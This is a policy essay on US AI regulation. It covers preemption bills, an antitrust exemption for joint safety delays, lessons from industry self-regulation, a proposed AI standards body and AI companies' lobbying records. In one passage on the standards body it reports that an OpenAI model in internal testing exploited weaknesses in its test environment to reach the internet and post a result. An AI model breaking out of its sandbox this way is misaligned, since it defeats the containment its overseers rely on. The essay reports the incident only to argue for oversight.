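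The developer would probably lose, because the FRONTIER Act preserves generally applicable laws, and negligence law applies to everybody. The June draft was safer because, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, it expressly preserved common-law remedies, meaning claims based on court decisions rather than statutes. The later bill's list of exceptions leaves them out, and putting them back would take one line.

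### Relief from competition law

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing on how much they will sell. Courts treat the clearest agreements as illegal whether or not they did any good. In other cases courts weigh the effects on competition, but public safety arguments do not usually succeed, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If three developers agreed to hold back their next models for six months, customers could sue them for three times any overcharge.

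This discourages some cooperation that the public would want. Chinese companies have been using distillation to copy American models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, has been cautious even about discussing how to detect distillation, and its members have not discussed how to counter it. Developers might also want to give the government 90 days with a new model instead of 30, but each would fear falling behind unless the others did the same.

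On July 23, 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced a bill to change this. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026) presents it mainly as a defence against Chinese espionage, but the bill would also let companies share information about serious AI risks, including weapons, loss of control and AI that improves itself. Companies could also agree to delay or limit the development, testing, release or use of AI, provided they first send the Justice Department a written notice of the risk and the restriction.

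The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) includes some safeguards. Companies that rely on the exemption would have to prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk. The Attorney General could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase AI risks overall. Just Security's article concludes that abuse would be "highly unlikely". Its authors' institute advised the sponsors on the bill.

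### Would it license a cartel?

The objection is that a cartel also restricts what its members sell, and that the bill would let one operate if it gave safety as the reason. Several details make this more than a slogan:

- The companies need only give notice. Nobody has to approve the agreement, and it has no time limit.
- The notice stays secret. A customer who is paying too much may never learn that an agreement exists.
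- The bill rules out price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts, but only in the part on sharing information. The part on joint delays has no such list.
- The agreement may limit "artificial intelligence", with no statement that it must be the companies' own. Read literally, three developers and a cloud provider could agree to refuse computing power to a fourth developer until it adopted their safeguards.

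The exclusive-purpose requirement should catch a crude cartel, because the companies would have to persuade a court that profit played at most an insubstantial part. It works less well when an agreement improves both safety and profit. In the earlier example of two developers racing, each was $3 billion better off if both stopped to test. Their lawyers could truthfully say that the purpose was safety and the $3 billion was a side effect. Even if customers then paid $4 billion more because better models arrived late, the Attorney General could not stop a genuine safety agreement for that reason alone.

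The precedent that supporters cite, a 2015 law, covers only half the bill. It protects companies that share information about cyber threats, and it seems to have given cautious lawyers the certainty they wanted, but it does not let software companies agree to limit their sales. The part of the new bill on sharing information follows that law closely and deserves to pass. Joint delays need more supervision. Congress could make each agreement expire after, say, 90 days unless the Justice Department renewed it, and require the notice to be published once the danger had passed. It could also ban boycotts and talk about prices in both parts of the bill.

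Rejecting joint delays altogether would be a mistake, though, because they can also end a race in which developers cut back on testing.

### Duties added and duties removed

| Text | Duties added | Relief given |
|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Almost none, since publishing was only a condition of protection | Negligence claims over the largest disasters |
| Great American AI Act draft | Safety frameworks, incident reports, outside verification | State laws on AI development, for three years |
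| FRONTIER Act | Similar duties, and emergency orders | State rules on disclosure, audits and incidents, with no end date; most claims against verifiers |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Similar duties, and a government test before release | State laws on "the same frontier safety risks" |
| Banks–Schiff bill | A written notice before a joint delay | Antitrust claims over safety agreements |

Comparing what a particular company must do with and without the law is better than counting the entries, which would be misleading because one exemption can outweigh five duties. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told Roll Call that a national law "should protect at least as much as it preempts", which is a sensible standard for this comparison.

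For Company A, the invented market leader, the FRONTIER Act falls short of that standard in 2027, when state duties may lapse before their federal replacements begin. By 2029 the Act would meet the standard fairly easily, at least compared with the state laws of 2026. Company A would have to report more kinds of incident than California requires, and report them sooner, and would be subject to licensed verifiers and emergency orders. Companies B and D would also have heavier duties than under SB 53. Developers do not regard such duties as trivial. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry critics complained about the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime".

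Company C is the bad case. Its models fall below the compute threshold, so the Act would give it no duties, yet no state could require it to report safety incidents.

The FRONTIER Act is therefore not deregulation in disguise if it is compared with existing state law. It may be if it is compared with the laws that states would otherwise pass by 2029, but nobody can know what those would be. The bill would be much easier to defend if it ended each state duty only when its federal replacement begins, blocked state rules only for companies that have the matching federal duty, and let the preemption clause expire after a few years unless Congress renews it. Company A would lose almost nothing from the first two changes if all it wants is a single set of rules. If a company in A's position lobbied against them, it would be reasonable to conclude that it also wanted fewer rules.

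## Self-regulation in other industries and the proposed AI standards body

While the federal bills were pending in Congress, three of the companies they would regulate began planning a private body to write AI safety standards. Other industries have tried this, with results ranging from nearly useless to fairly impressive. Success depended mostly on what happened to members that broke the rules.

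### Chemicals

In December 1984 gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with the Responsible Care programme, which it made a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport, and each company reported its own progress. The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but it expelled none in the programme's first decade.

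In 2000 two business-school researchers, Andrew King and Michael Lenox, published the best-known test of whether the promises had changed anything. They followed about 3,600 plants owned by some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. American factories above a certain size must report their releases of each listed toxic chemical to the government, so King and Lenox had figures for both members and non-members. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's releases with the norm for its size and line of business.

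Members improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions were falling throughout the industry, so the association could truthfully say that its members' emissions were falling, even though the programme had not sped this up. King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties, which let a company benefit from the programme's reputation while doing very little. Companies with well-known brands and heavier pollution, which had the most use for a good reputation, were more likely to belong.

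Two later studies by the economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, using data up to 2001, complicate this. They found that members' plants released about 16 percent more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme, but had roughly two-thirds fewer accidents. One plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while a slow leak into a river mostly harms other people. If so, the codes helped where companies already had their own reasons to be careful.

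From 2005 the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. Companies no longer simply graded themselves, but the auditors check that a company has procedures for finding and fixing its hazards, and a company can have excellent procedures and still run a dirty plant. The association has since reported falling emissions and few injuries among its members. Like its figures from the 1990s, these figures don't show how members would have done without the programme. King and Lenox's data end well before certification began, so their result is evidence only against unaudited promises.

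### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 hurt every American company that owned a reactor, including those that had done nothing wrong. By the end of the year, they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because each company's future depended on how carefully the others ran their plants.

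INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years. The team includes experienced staff from other companies' plants, who watch operators at work, read maintenance records and compare what they find with INPO's standards. INPO then grades the plant. It does not publish the grades, but the chief executives of the other companies hear them at a private meeting, where an executive whose plant did badly has to face peers whose businesses that plant puts at risk.

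The companies are also linked financially. They own a mutual insurer that requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Under the nuclear liability law, every operator helps to pay for a disaster at one site, so a company with ten reactors could owe about $1.66 billion for another company's mistake.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO probably contributed to the decline, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, also tightened its rules after the accident. The two effects are hard to separate because every operator joined INPO, which left no non-members for comparison.

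Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows that INPO's peer pressure was not enough without the regulator. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the owner failed to make the changes INPO wanted. In 1987 the NRC found that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then wrote a scathing report on the owner's management, and the company's top executives soon left.

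Even together, an industry body and a government regulator can miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had caught it in time.

### Brokerage

FINRA, the industry-funded body that Hassabis took as his model, oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), according to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026). Members of the public must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board.

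FINRA is called a self-regulatory organization, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. FINRA can inspect and fine its members, suspend brokers or ban them for life, and expel firms, which generally puts them out of business. The SEC approves FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, so FINRA's most severe penalty depends on a government agency's agreement.

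FINRA's rules are therefore binding, but many brokers break them and keep working. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of every American financial adviser from 2005 to 2015, most of them registered with FINRA. Seven percent had a record of misconduct, and about a third of those were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms hired many of them within a year.

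Kahn (2026) reports further complaints about FINRA in *A FINRA for AI?*. Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", but applied the label to none in the first year. SLCG, a consulting firm, counted at least 13 brokerages that deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding misconduct, but anyone can check the public records it used.

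These failures don't show that a government agency would do better. Nobody has compared FINRA with an SEC that inspected every broker itself, and the SEC would need a much larger budget to do those inspections.

### Gene splicing

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another. Some worried that they might accidentally create a dangerous microbe. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks, and their colleagues complied. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions that matched the danger. For riskier experiments they wanted sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them.

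The agreement at Asilomar, often called a triumph of self-regulation, was not binding by itself. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, turned it into detailed guidelines in 1976. A university that ignored them could lose its grants. After Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without the necessary approval, the NIH took away some of his funding.

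The guidelines did not bind private companies, because they had no grants to lose. Genentech, the first big company built on gene splicing, started the same year the guidelines appeared. Congress considered several bills to cover industry but passed none. Companies mostly said they would follow the guidelines anyway, partly because they feared legislation, but no federal official could inspect their laboratories. Cambridge, Massachusetts, did better within its borders by passing an ordinance in 1977 that applied to everyone.

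The gap did little harm because, by luck, the feared microbes never appeared, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines within a few years. If the early fears had been right, company laboratories would have been as dangerous as university ones, but the rules would have covered only the universities.

### What made the rules bind

| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA | Gene-splicing guidelines |
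|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Fewer than 200 companies | A few dozen utilities | More than 3,000 firms | Hundreds of laboratories |
| Could others see a violation? | Seldom, since companies graded themselves | Usually, through inspections | Often, through complaints and trading records | Seldom |
| Penalty | Expulsion, never used | Bad grades, higher premiums, risk to insurance | Fines, bans, expulsion | Loss of grants |
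| Did one member's accident hurt the rest? | Somewhat | Very much | Little | Scientists feared it would |
| Government behind the rules | None | NRC | SEC | NIH, for grant holders only |

A small membership helps because each company can watch the others, but FINRA binds more than 3,000 firms, and Responsible Care failed with far fewer. The penalty and the government's backing for it seem to matter more. Four cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since INPO met nearly all of them at once.

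A shared fate is also less helpful than it sounds. Suppose a serious accident at any of five AI developers would cost the industry $100 billion, split equally among them. One developer could earn an extra $500 million by skipping a safety test and reaching the market sooner, but this would raise its chance of causing an accident by one percentage point. That adds $1 billion to the industry's expected costs. The developer bears only $200 million of this, so it expects to gain $300 million by skipping the test.

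The other four lose $800 million between them and would like to stop it. To do so, they need a penalty above $300 million if they always detect a skipped test, and above $600 million if they detect it only half the time. A shared fate gives members a reason to create a strict body, but the body still needs inspectors and penalties.

### Hassabis's proposal

Hassabis published his proposal for an AI standards body on July 14, 2026. The industry would probably provide most of the funding, which would have to cover top technical staff and large-scale testing. The board would include independent experts and people from the open-source community. Hassabis told Axios that he wanted most members to be independent and hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

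The body would choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and any model that scored above certain marks would count as frontier-class. Before releasing such a model, its developer would let the body examine it for dangerous skills in areas such as hacking and biology, and for signs of deception. Developers would help design the tests at first. Later the body would write its own and keep them secret, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. It would replace outdated tests perhaps every three months.

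Once the tests had been shown to work, models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them to enter the US market. Hassabis also wants the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger is great enough.

The proposed body would have fewer members than INPO had, because the United States has only about five frontier developers. The number is small partly because it leaves out foreign companies. Kahn reported in July that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, almost equalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot would have little reason to join a voluntary American body. It would have much more reason if membership were required to sell to Americans, though people could still download open-weight models from abroad.

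Violations would be hard to detect because the body would examine a model shortly before release, by which time staff may have been using it for months. Kahn describes an OpenAI model that received conflicting instructions about where to post a result while it was still in internal testing. It spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its test environment to reach the internet and post the result there. OpenAI discovered this and reported it voluntarily. A body that examines only models nearing release might never have learned of it.

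The wording on timing is also weak. Hassabis wrote that developers would share a model "up to 30 days before release", which makes 30 days the maximum, so a developer could comply by handing over its model two days before launch. Kahn summarised the proposal as "at least 30 days", which would be a much better rule.

The voluntary stage would also have almost no penalty. Hassabis says that designation as a frontier lab would carry prestige, which may attract companies. Chemical companies also liked the prestige of Responsible Care. But a company that expects a bad result loses less by staying away than by failing in public.

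The later stage would be very different, because losing access to the American market would hurt a developer more than any fine FINRA has imposed. It could also let established companies control who may enter the market, which is the danger Stigler described. A majority-independent board would partly protect against this, but Hassabis does not say who would appoint it. The Alpine case suggests a better protection, which is for a government agency to review any exclusion before it takes effect. Congress would probably have to pass a law for this stage, because a private body cannot ban a product and the SEC's authority concerns securities.

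A large AI accident would clearly hurt all the developers, but a small one might help the rivals of the developer responsible, because they compete for the same customers. When the government froze Anthropic's models in June, a customer who needed a strong model at once could turn to OpenAI or Google. By contrast, when Three Mile Island hurt the utilities in 1979, most of them sold electricity in their own territories, so a plant manager could teach a neighbour his best methods without losing customers.

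As for the threat from government, it was unusually credible in July, just after the export-control order. It weakened over the next two months.

### Five objections

Later that month, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, who all have experience in government, discussed the proposal in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations. They think a body inspired by FINRA could be reasonable, but they name five unresolved problems: independence, access and talent, measurement, national security, and legitimacy.

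On independence, they compare the plan to credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds. They doubt that a public majority on the board is enough, because public members' interests can shift over time. They would instead split the work in three. Only funders outside the industry would pay for defining "safe" and "tested." Companies would fund shared testing equipment, and institutions with a record of serving the public would do the evaluations. They suggest pairing RAND, a research institution with decades of classified work, with a civil liberties group such as the Center for Democracy & Technology.

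The division is sensible, but the authors don't say who would provide the outside money. Outside funding may matter less than they think. The NRC gets nearly all of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, but the law sets those fees, so the companies can't stop paying when they dislike a decision, the way members of a voluntary AI body could.

Nguyen and colleagues do address this in their second remedy. Today a company lets outsiders examine a model when it chooses to, one release at a time and under a confidentiality agreement. Their remedy would have each company promise money and access together for several years, so that it can't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models that the company uses only internally. This is probably their most valuable suggestion, because it would fill the largest gap in Hassabis's plan and the companies could do it by contract without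 waiting for Congress.

The shortage of talent is harder to fix, since most people who can test frontier models work for the companies that build them. The authors want scholarships in return for public service, stable careers for evaluators, and rules on conflicts of interest. But overly strict conflict rules can leave nobody to hire. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic. His replacement resigned after about three months, Kahn reported.

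The science of measuring a frontier model's dangers is not settled. Tests stop being useful once models reach the top score, testers often don't report how uncertain their results are, and a certificate may mean little once the developer updates the model. The proposal is therefore to certify a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, and to admit openly that early results are provisional. Responsible Care is a reason to be cautious about this approach. Certifying procedures is worthwhile, but if the body certifies nothing else, a developer with a well-run safety department could pass even if its model is dangerous. The body should also test the models, even though the tests are imperfect.

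The AI standards body would face a national security problem that FINRA never had. A finding that a model can help to build a weapon may itself be secret, and a body with early access to every developer's best model would be an obvious target for spies. Under the proposal, a small group with security clearance would pass on intelligence about threats, but the government would not write the tests. The body would publish overall ratings, give the developer more detail in confidence and classify only the details of dangerous capabilities. The proposal also recommends settling these rules before the first secret finding, because officials tend to classify more when nobody has set a limit.

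Lastly, they doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept the findings of a body funded by American companies. The American public might not trust it either if it ignored jobs, privacy and inequality. They propose reserving seats for allied governments and public interest groups, and protecting funding for tests in areas such as privacy. They don't discuss the drawback of this broader remit. INPO worked partly because it had one job that all its members understood, and members of a body that also had to measure inequality would find it harder to agree. Allied governments have a stronger claim to seats at the start than public interest groups do, because their citizens would use the same models and face the same catastrophes.

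### From the White House to a private plan

The proposal was popular at first. Altman and Elon Musk called it thoughtful, and Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed it, according to Kahn. Even David Sacks, who had called the push for oversight an attempt at regulatory capture, saw merit in the proposal and preferred it to direct government regulation. His preference is a little odd, because an industry can steer a body it funds more easily than it can steer a government agency. It makes more sense if he mainly fears government licensing. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who runs a safety nonprofit, wanted a precise timetable for making the voluntary stage mandatory.

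By July 20 the White House was also considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Kahn adds that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the plan and that the SEC would oversee the new body. The SEC is the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulatory organisation, which explains the choice, but it has no particular knowledge of AI.

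The plan then lost its government component. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly advised Trump against an industry standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). On September 15, OpenAI confirmed that it was working on one with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies intended to go ahead without government oversight.

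*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal supervision, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. The new body's name was tentative, and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had set out what it could do to a member that broke those standards.

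At the end of September, Trump met the heads of the main AI companies, and the White House announced a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they agreed to strong internal controls and independent audits, and the United States would keep to self-regulation. The commitment is voluntary, although the article's title describes it as "morally binding".

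In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls this outcome in many ways a positive step that leaves other questions open. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. Concern about White House control is reasonable after the improvised orders of June. But federal agencies back both FINRA and INPO without doing their daily work. Congress could give an AI body similar backing and let a court review its decisions, which would protect companies from a hostile White House better than having no law.

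Britain is not providing the missing authority either. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published in October, the AI Security Institute offered its expertise to an industry-wide effort on standards but said it was not seeking to mandate requirements.

Although the companies modelled their plan on FINRA, what remained by the autumn looked more like Responsible Care. Membership would be voluntary, no agency would supervise the body, and a member might lose nothing by breaking a rule. The companies did ask for supervision first, and that counts in their favour when judging their motives. It does not make the body any stronger. If they never win federal backing, they could still borrow some of what made INPO work:

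- Each member could deposit a large sum that it would forfeit for skipping a test. In the earlier example, $700 million would be enough even if the others caught only half the violations.
- The body could have the right to publish a failing result without the member's consent.
- Insurers and large customers, including government departments, could refuse to deal with developers that had not joined or had been expelled.

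The last of these needs care, because companies that organise a boycott of a rival risk an antitrust suit. A customer that decides for itself to buy only from members runs much less risk, and the federal government is a very large customer. None of this would bind a developer that stayed out and sold mainly to private customers. Meta signed the Joint Commitment, but Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump suggests Meta might be the first to stay out.

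## Comparing the request with the proposer's conduct

Anyone who read only the Joint Commitment that Meta signed would have missed Zuckerberg's reported advice to Trump. A proposal shows what a company asks for in public, but to judge how much the company wants the rule it proposes, a reader has to look at what the company does when a rule might bind it.

Publicly supporting regulation costs a company little unless its support makes an expensive law more likely to pass. Suppose a bill would cost a company $100 million. If the company's endorsement raises the chance of passage by ten percentage points, the endorsement costs it $10 million on average. If the bill has almost no chance of passing and the endorsement adds only 0.1 percentage points, the average cost is $100,000, and the company gets the same favourable headlines. An endorsement is the best evidence that a company wants regulation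 when the bill is close to passing and would be expensive for the company.

Readers can compare a company's public requests with its private lobbying, its general support for regulation with its position on particular bills, and its promises with its record of keeping them.

### Public requests and private lobbying

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to regulate his industry. In his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), he suggested that the government consider licensing or registration for models "above a crucial threshold of capabilities". He wanted companies to test such models before release, involve outsiders in the testing, and publish the results. He also proposed a US or global agency to issue the licences, according to PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023).

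OpenAI had made a rather different request in Europe. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published a seven-page paper that the company had sent to EU officials in September 2022, while they were negotiating the AI Act. The draft put heavy duties on "high-risk" systems, and OpenAI argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 should not fall into that category by default. It asked officials to:

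- drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and rely on labelling instead
- let developers update a model quickly for safety reasons, without a long official assessment first
- leave out some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions

The version the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not include the amendment and added an exemption for systems that only assist human decisions. It gave makers of large general-purpose models a shorter list of duties instead. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its views, and that both the law and the technology had changed a great deal since then.

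This is weaker evidence of hypocrisy than the article's title implies. The paper came eight months before the Senate hearing, and Altman could want licences for the most capable future models and still think that GPT-3 did not need heavy regulation. His warning to reporters in London in the month of the hearing, that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act, is harder to explain, though he soon withdrew it.

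Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now made a better criticism of the paper, which was that OpenAI described its safety measures at length and called them industry-leading, but used them as a reason to avoid the high-risk category. A company that wanted binding rules could have proposed them as a legal minimum for everyone. An EU official who knew about OpenAI's first meeting with the European Commission, in June 2022, said the company had not explained what good regulation would look like.

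The documents also don't show that OpenAI caused the changes. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the makers of general-purpose models, and legislators may have had their own doubts about the amendment. The documents alone therefore don't meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture.

The evidence is also uneven, because Perrigo could get these papers only through European freedom of information rules. American lobbying disclosures list how much a company spent and which bills or topics it discussed, but they need not include what its lobbyists asked for. A company that lobbies mainly in Washington may look more consistent than one that lobbies in Brussels only because less of its lobbying is public. A proposer could remove much of the suspicion by publishing every policy paper it sends to officials.

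### General support and actual bills

California's SB 1047 was an early test of whether AI companies would accept a binding safety law. It would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans and to be able to shut a model down. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that didn't comply.

Anthropic first offered to support the bill if legislators amended it. It wanted them to drop a planned state agency for frontier models and sharply limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. Legislators accepted many of its changes and rejected many others. In a letter to Governor Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill roughly halfway between its own version and the original, and judged that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it said it was not certain.

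On the same day, OpenAI (2024) wrote to the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. The company said the federal government should regulate AI, and that the bill could slow innovation and drive talent out of California. Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024) quotes Wiener's reply that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill". Google and Meta also sent him letters raising concerns, according to a Reuters story in ThePrint, and Meta thought the bill would make California a bad place to develop AI. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill.

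The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a position similar to OpenAI's. Its *Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) accepted that government has an important role in regulating AI but urged a veto, calling the bill premature and a duplicate of federal efforts. Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, but because it left out small models.

A company may oppose a bill in good faith because it is badly drafted. Anthropic named the changes it wanted and moved towards support after legislators made many of them, which is fairly good evidence of good faith. A company that only wanted to stop the bill could have kept raising new objections. But the changes also weakened the bill, so while Anthropic's letter shows that it was willing to accept a moderate law, we can't tell from it whether Anthropic would have accepted a strict one.

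OpenAI's objection was about which government should act, so Wiener's complaint that it criticised no provision doesn't settle much. A better test is whether the company supported an equally strong federal bill. A few weeks earlier it had endorsed three Senate bills, on a federal institute for AI testing and standards, computing resources for researchers, and AI education. None of them would have required a developer to test a model or hold one back, whereas the bill OpenAI opposed was binding and close to passing.

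Another check is whether a company changes its position when its stated reason disappears. In 2024 the Chamber could fairly point to federal efforts, because President Biden's executive order required developers of very large models to report their safety tests. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which left less for a state law to duplicate. Two months later OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. By then, a company worried only about duplication would have had less reason to oppose state laws.

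| Date | OpenAI's position | Main reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | The EU should not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default | Its existing safeguards |
| May 2023 | The US should consider licensing or registering the most capable models | Powerful models need safety requirements |
| August 2024 | California should not pass SB 1047 | Rules should be federal |
| March 2025 | Federal policy should override state AI laws, with voluntary cooperation | Competition with China |
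| May 2025 | Altman told senators that requiring approval before release would be disastrous | The American lead in AI |
| June 2026 | The federal government should have to test the most capable models but should not be able to block them | No single gatekeeper should decide |

OpenAI may have changed its positions because AI changed so much between GPT-3 and the models of 2026. But its positions also followed the political mood, as Yandle's theory would predict. Senators wanted regulation in 2023, the new administration did not in early 2025, and by June 2026 the government was intervening in model releases. OpenAI could make the more generous explanation convincing by saying what it learned between May 2025 and June 2026 that changed its view of mandatory testing.

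Anthropic's position moved too, but towards stricter enforcement. In 2024 it wanted to limit what the state could do before harm occurred, and in 2026 Amodei wanted the government to be able to "block or deter" the release of dangerous models. This change is more burdensome for the company, although a federal power it helps to design may suit it better than a state power designed by others.

### SB 53 and the subpoenas

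Anthropic endorsed Wiener's later bill, SB 53, in 2025, five days before the legislature passed it. The timing made the endorsement useful, but the law mostly required what Anthropic already did. Anthropic's qualified letter on SB 1047 is therefore better evidence that the company is willing to accept a burden than its full endorsement of SB 53.

OpenAI did not oppose SB 53 by name, but it wrote to Newsom that August to ask that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or worked with the federal testing agency. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed it as a step towards a common national approach, and Meta called it positive.

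OpenAI's treatment of the bill's supporters drew more criticism. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, a small nonprofit that sponsored SB 53, revealed in October 2025 that OpenAI had sent him a subpoena demanding, among other things, his private messages about the bill. Calvin accused the company of using its lawsuit with Musk to intimidate critics. OpenAI's Jason Kwon replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the lawsuit and that the company wanted to know who was funding it. That would justify questions about Encode's donors, but it is a poor reason to demand Calvin's messages about the bill.

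A company can also let a trade association oppose a bill instead of doing so itself. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that these associations generally lobby against any rules for general-purpose AI, and two European interviewees suspected that the largest members have more control over what the associations say. A company that supports a bill its association opposes can publicly disagree with the association or leave it. If it does neither, it gets credit for supporting the bill while its membership fees help fund the opposition.

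### Money on both sides

Election spending is stronger evidence of what people in the industry want than their public statements are. In August 2025 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC. Super PACs can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future raised about $125 million in 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. It says it wants a single national framework for AI instead of a patchwork of state laws.

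Meta started its own groups to support candidates in state elections and had put about $65 million into them by early 2026. By contrast, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic explained that large sums were already going to organisations opposed to such safeguards. Brad Carson, one of Public First's leaders, is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, whose criticisms of the FRONTIER Act came up earlier. Readers should know about the donation, though it does not make those criticisms wrong.

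The two sides soon spent money against each other in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future opposed Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's RAISE Act, and a group linked to Public First supported him. A few months later, OpenAI's blueprint described the act as part of the foundation for a federal law, even though the company's president had helped pay for the campaign against Bores.

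OpenAI responds that Brockman gave his own money and that the company does not fund the super PAC. The distinction matters because the donation is better evidence about Brockman than about his employer. But he is OpenAI's president, and legislators deciding whether to oppose the company are unlikely to treat his donation as unrelated to it. OpenAI could reduce this confusion by saying publicly which of the super PAC's campaigns it disagrees with.

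Anthropic's spending matches its public position, and a company is unlikely to spend $20 million on a bluff. The spending shows that the company wants regulation, but not that the regulation it wants is good for anyone else. Philip Morris also worked hard for the law that protected its existing cigarettes. When a company's conduct matches its request, a reader can stop worrying that the request is insincere and go back to examining the text of the proposal.

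### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing, security and public reporting. Nine more companies joined later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked how well all 16 had kept their commitments by the end of 2024.

Researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers to look for dangerous behaviour. For each question, they searched the company's public documents and gave the company a point if they found enough evidence. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question, agreed on about three-quarters, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

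The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80 and Google with 76.7. Apple came last with 13.3, but it had signed a year after the first group and so had less time. The three companies that asked for rules in 2026 had the three best scores, which counts modestly in their favour.

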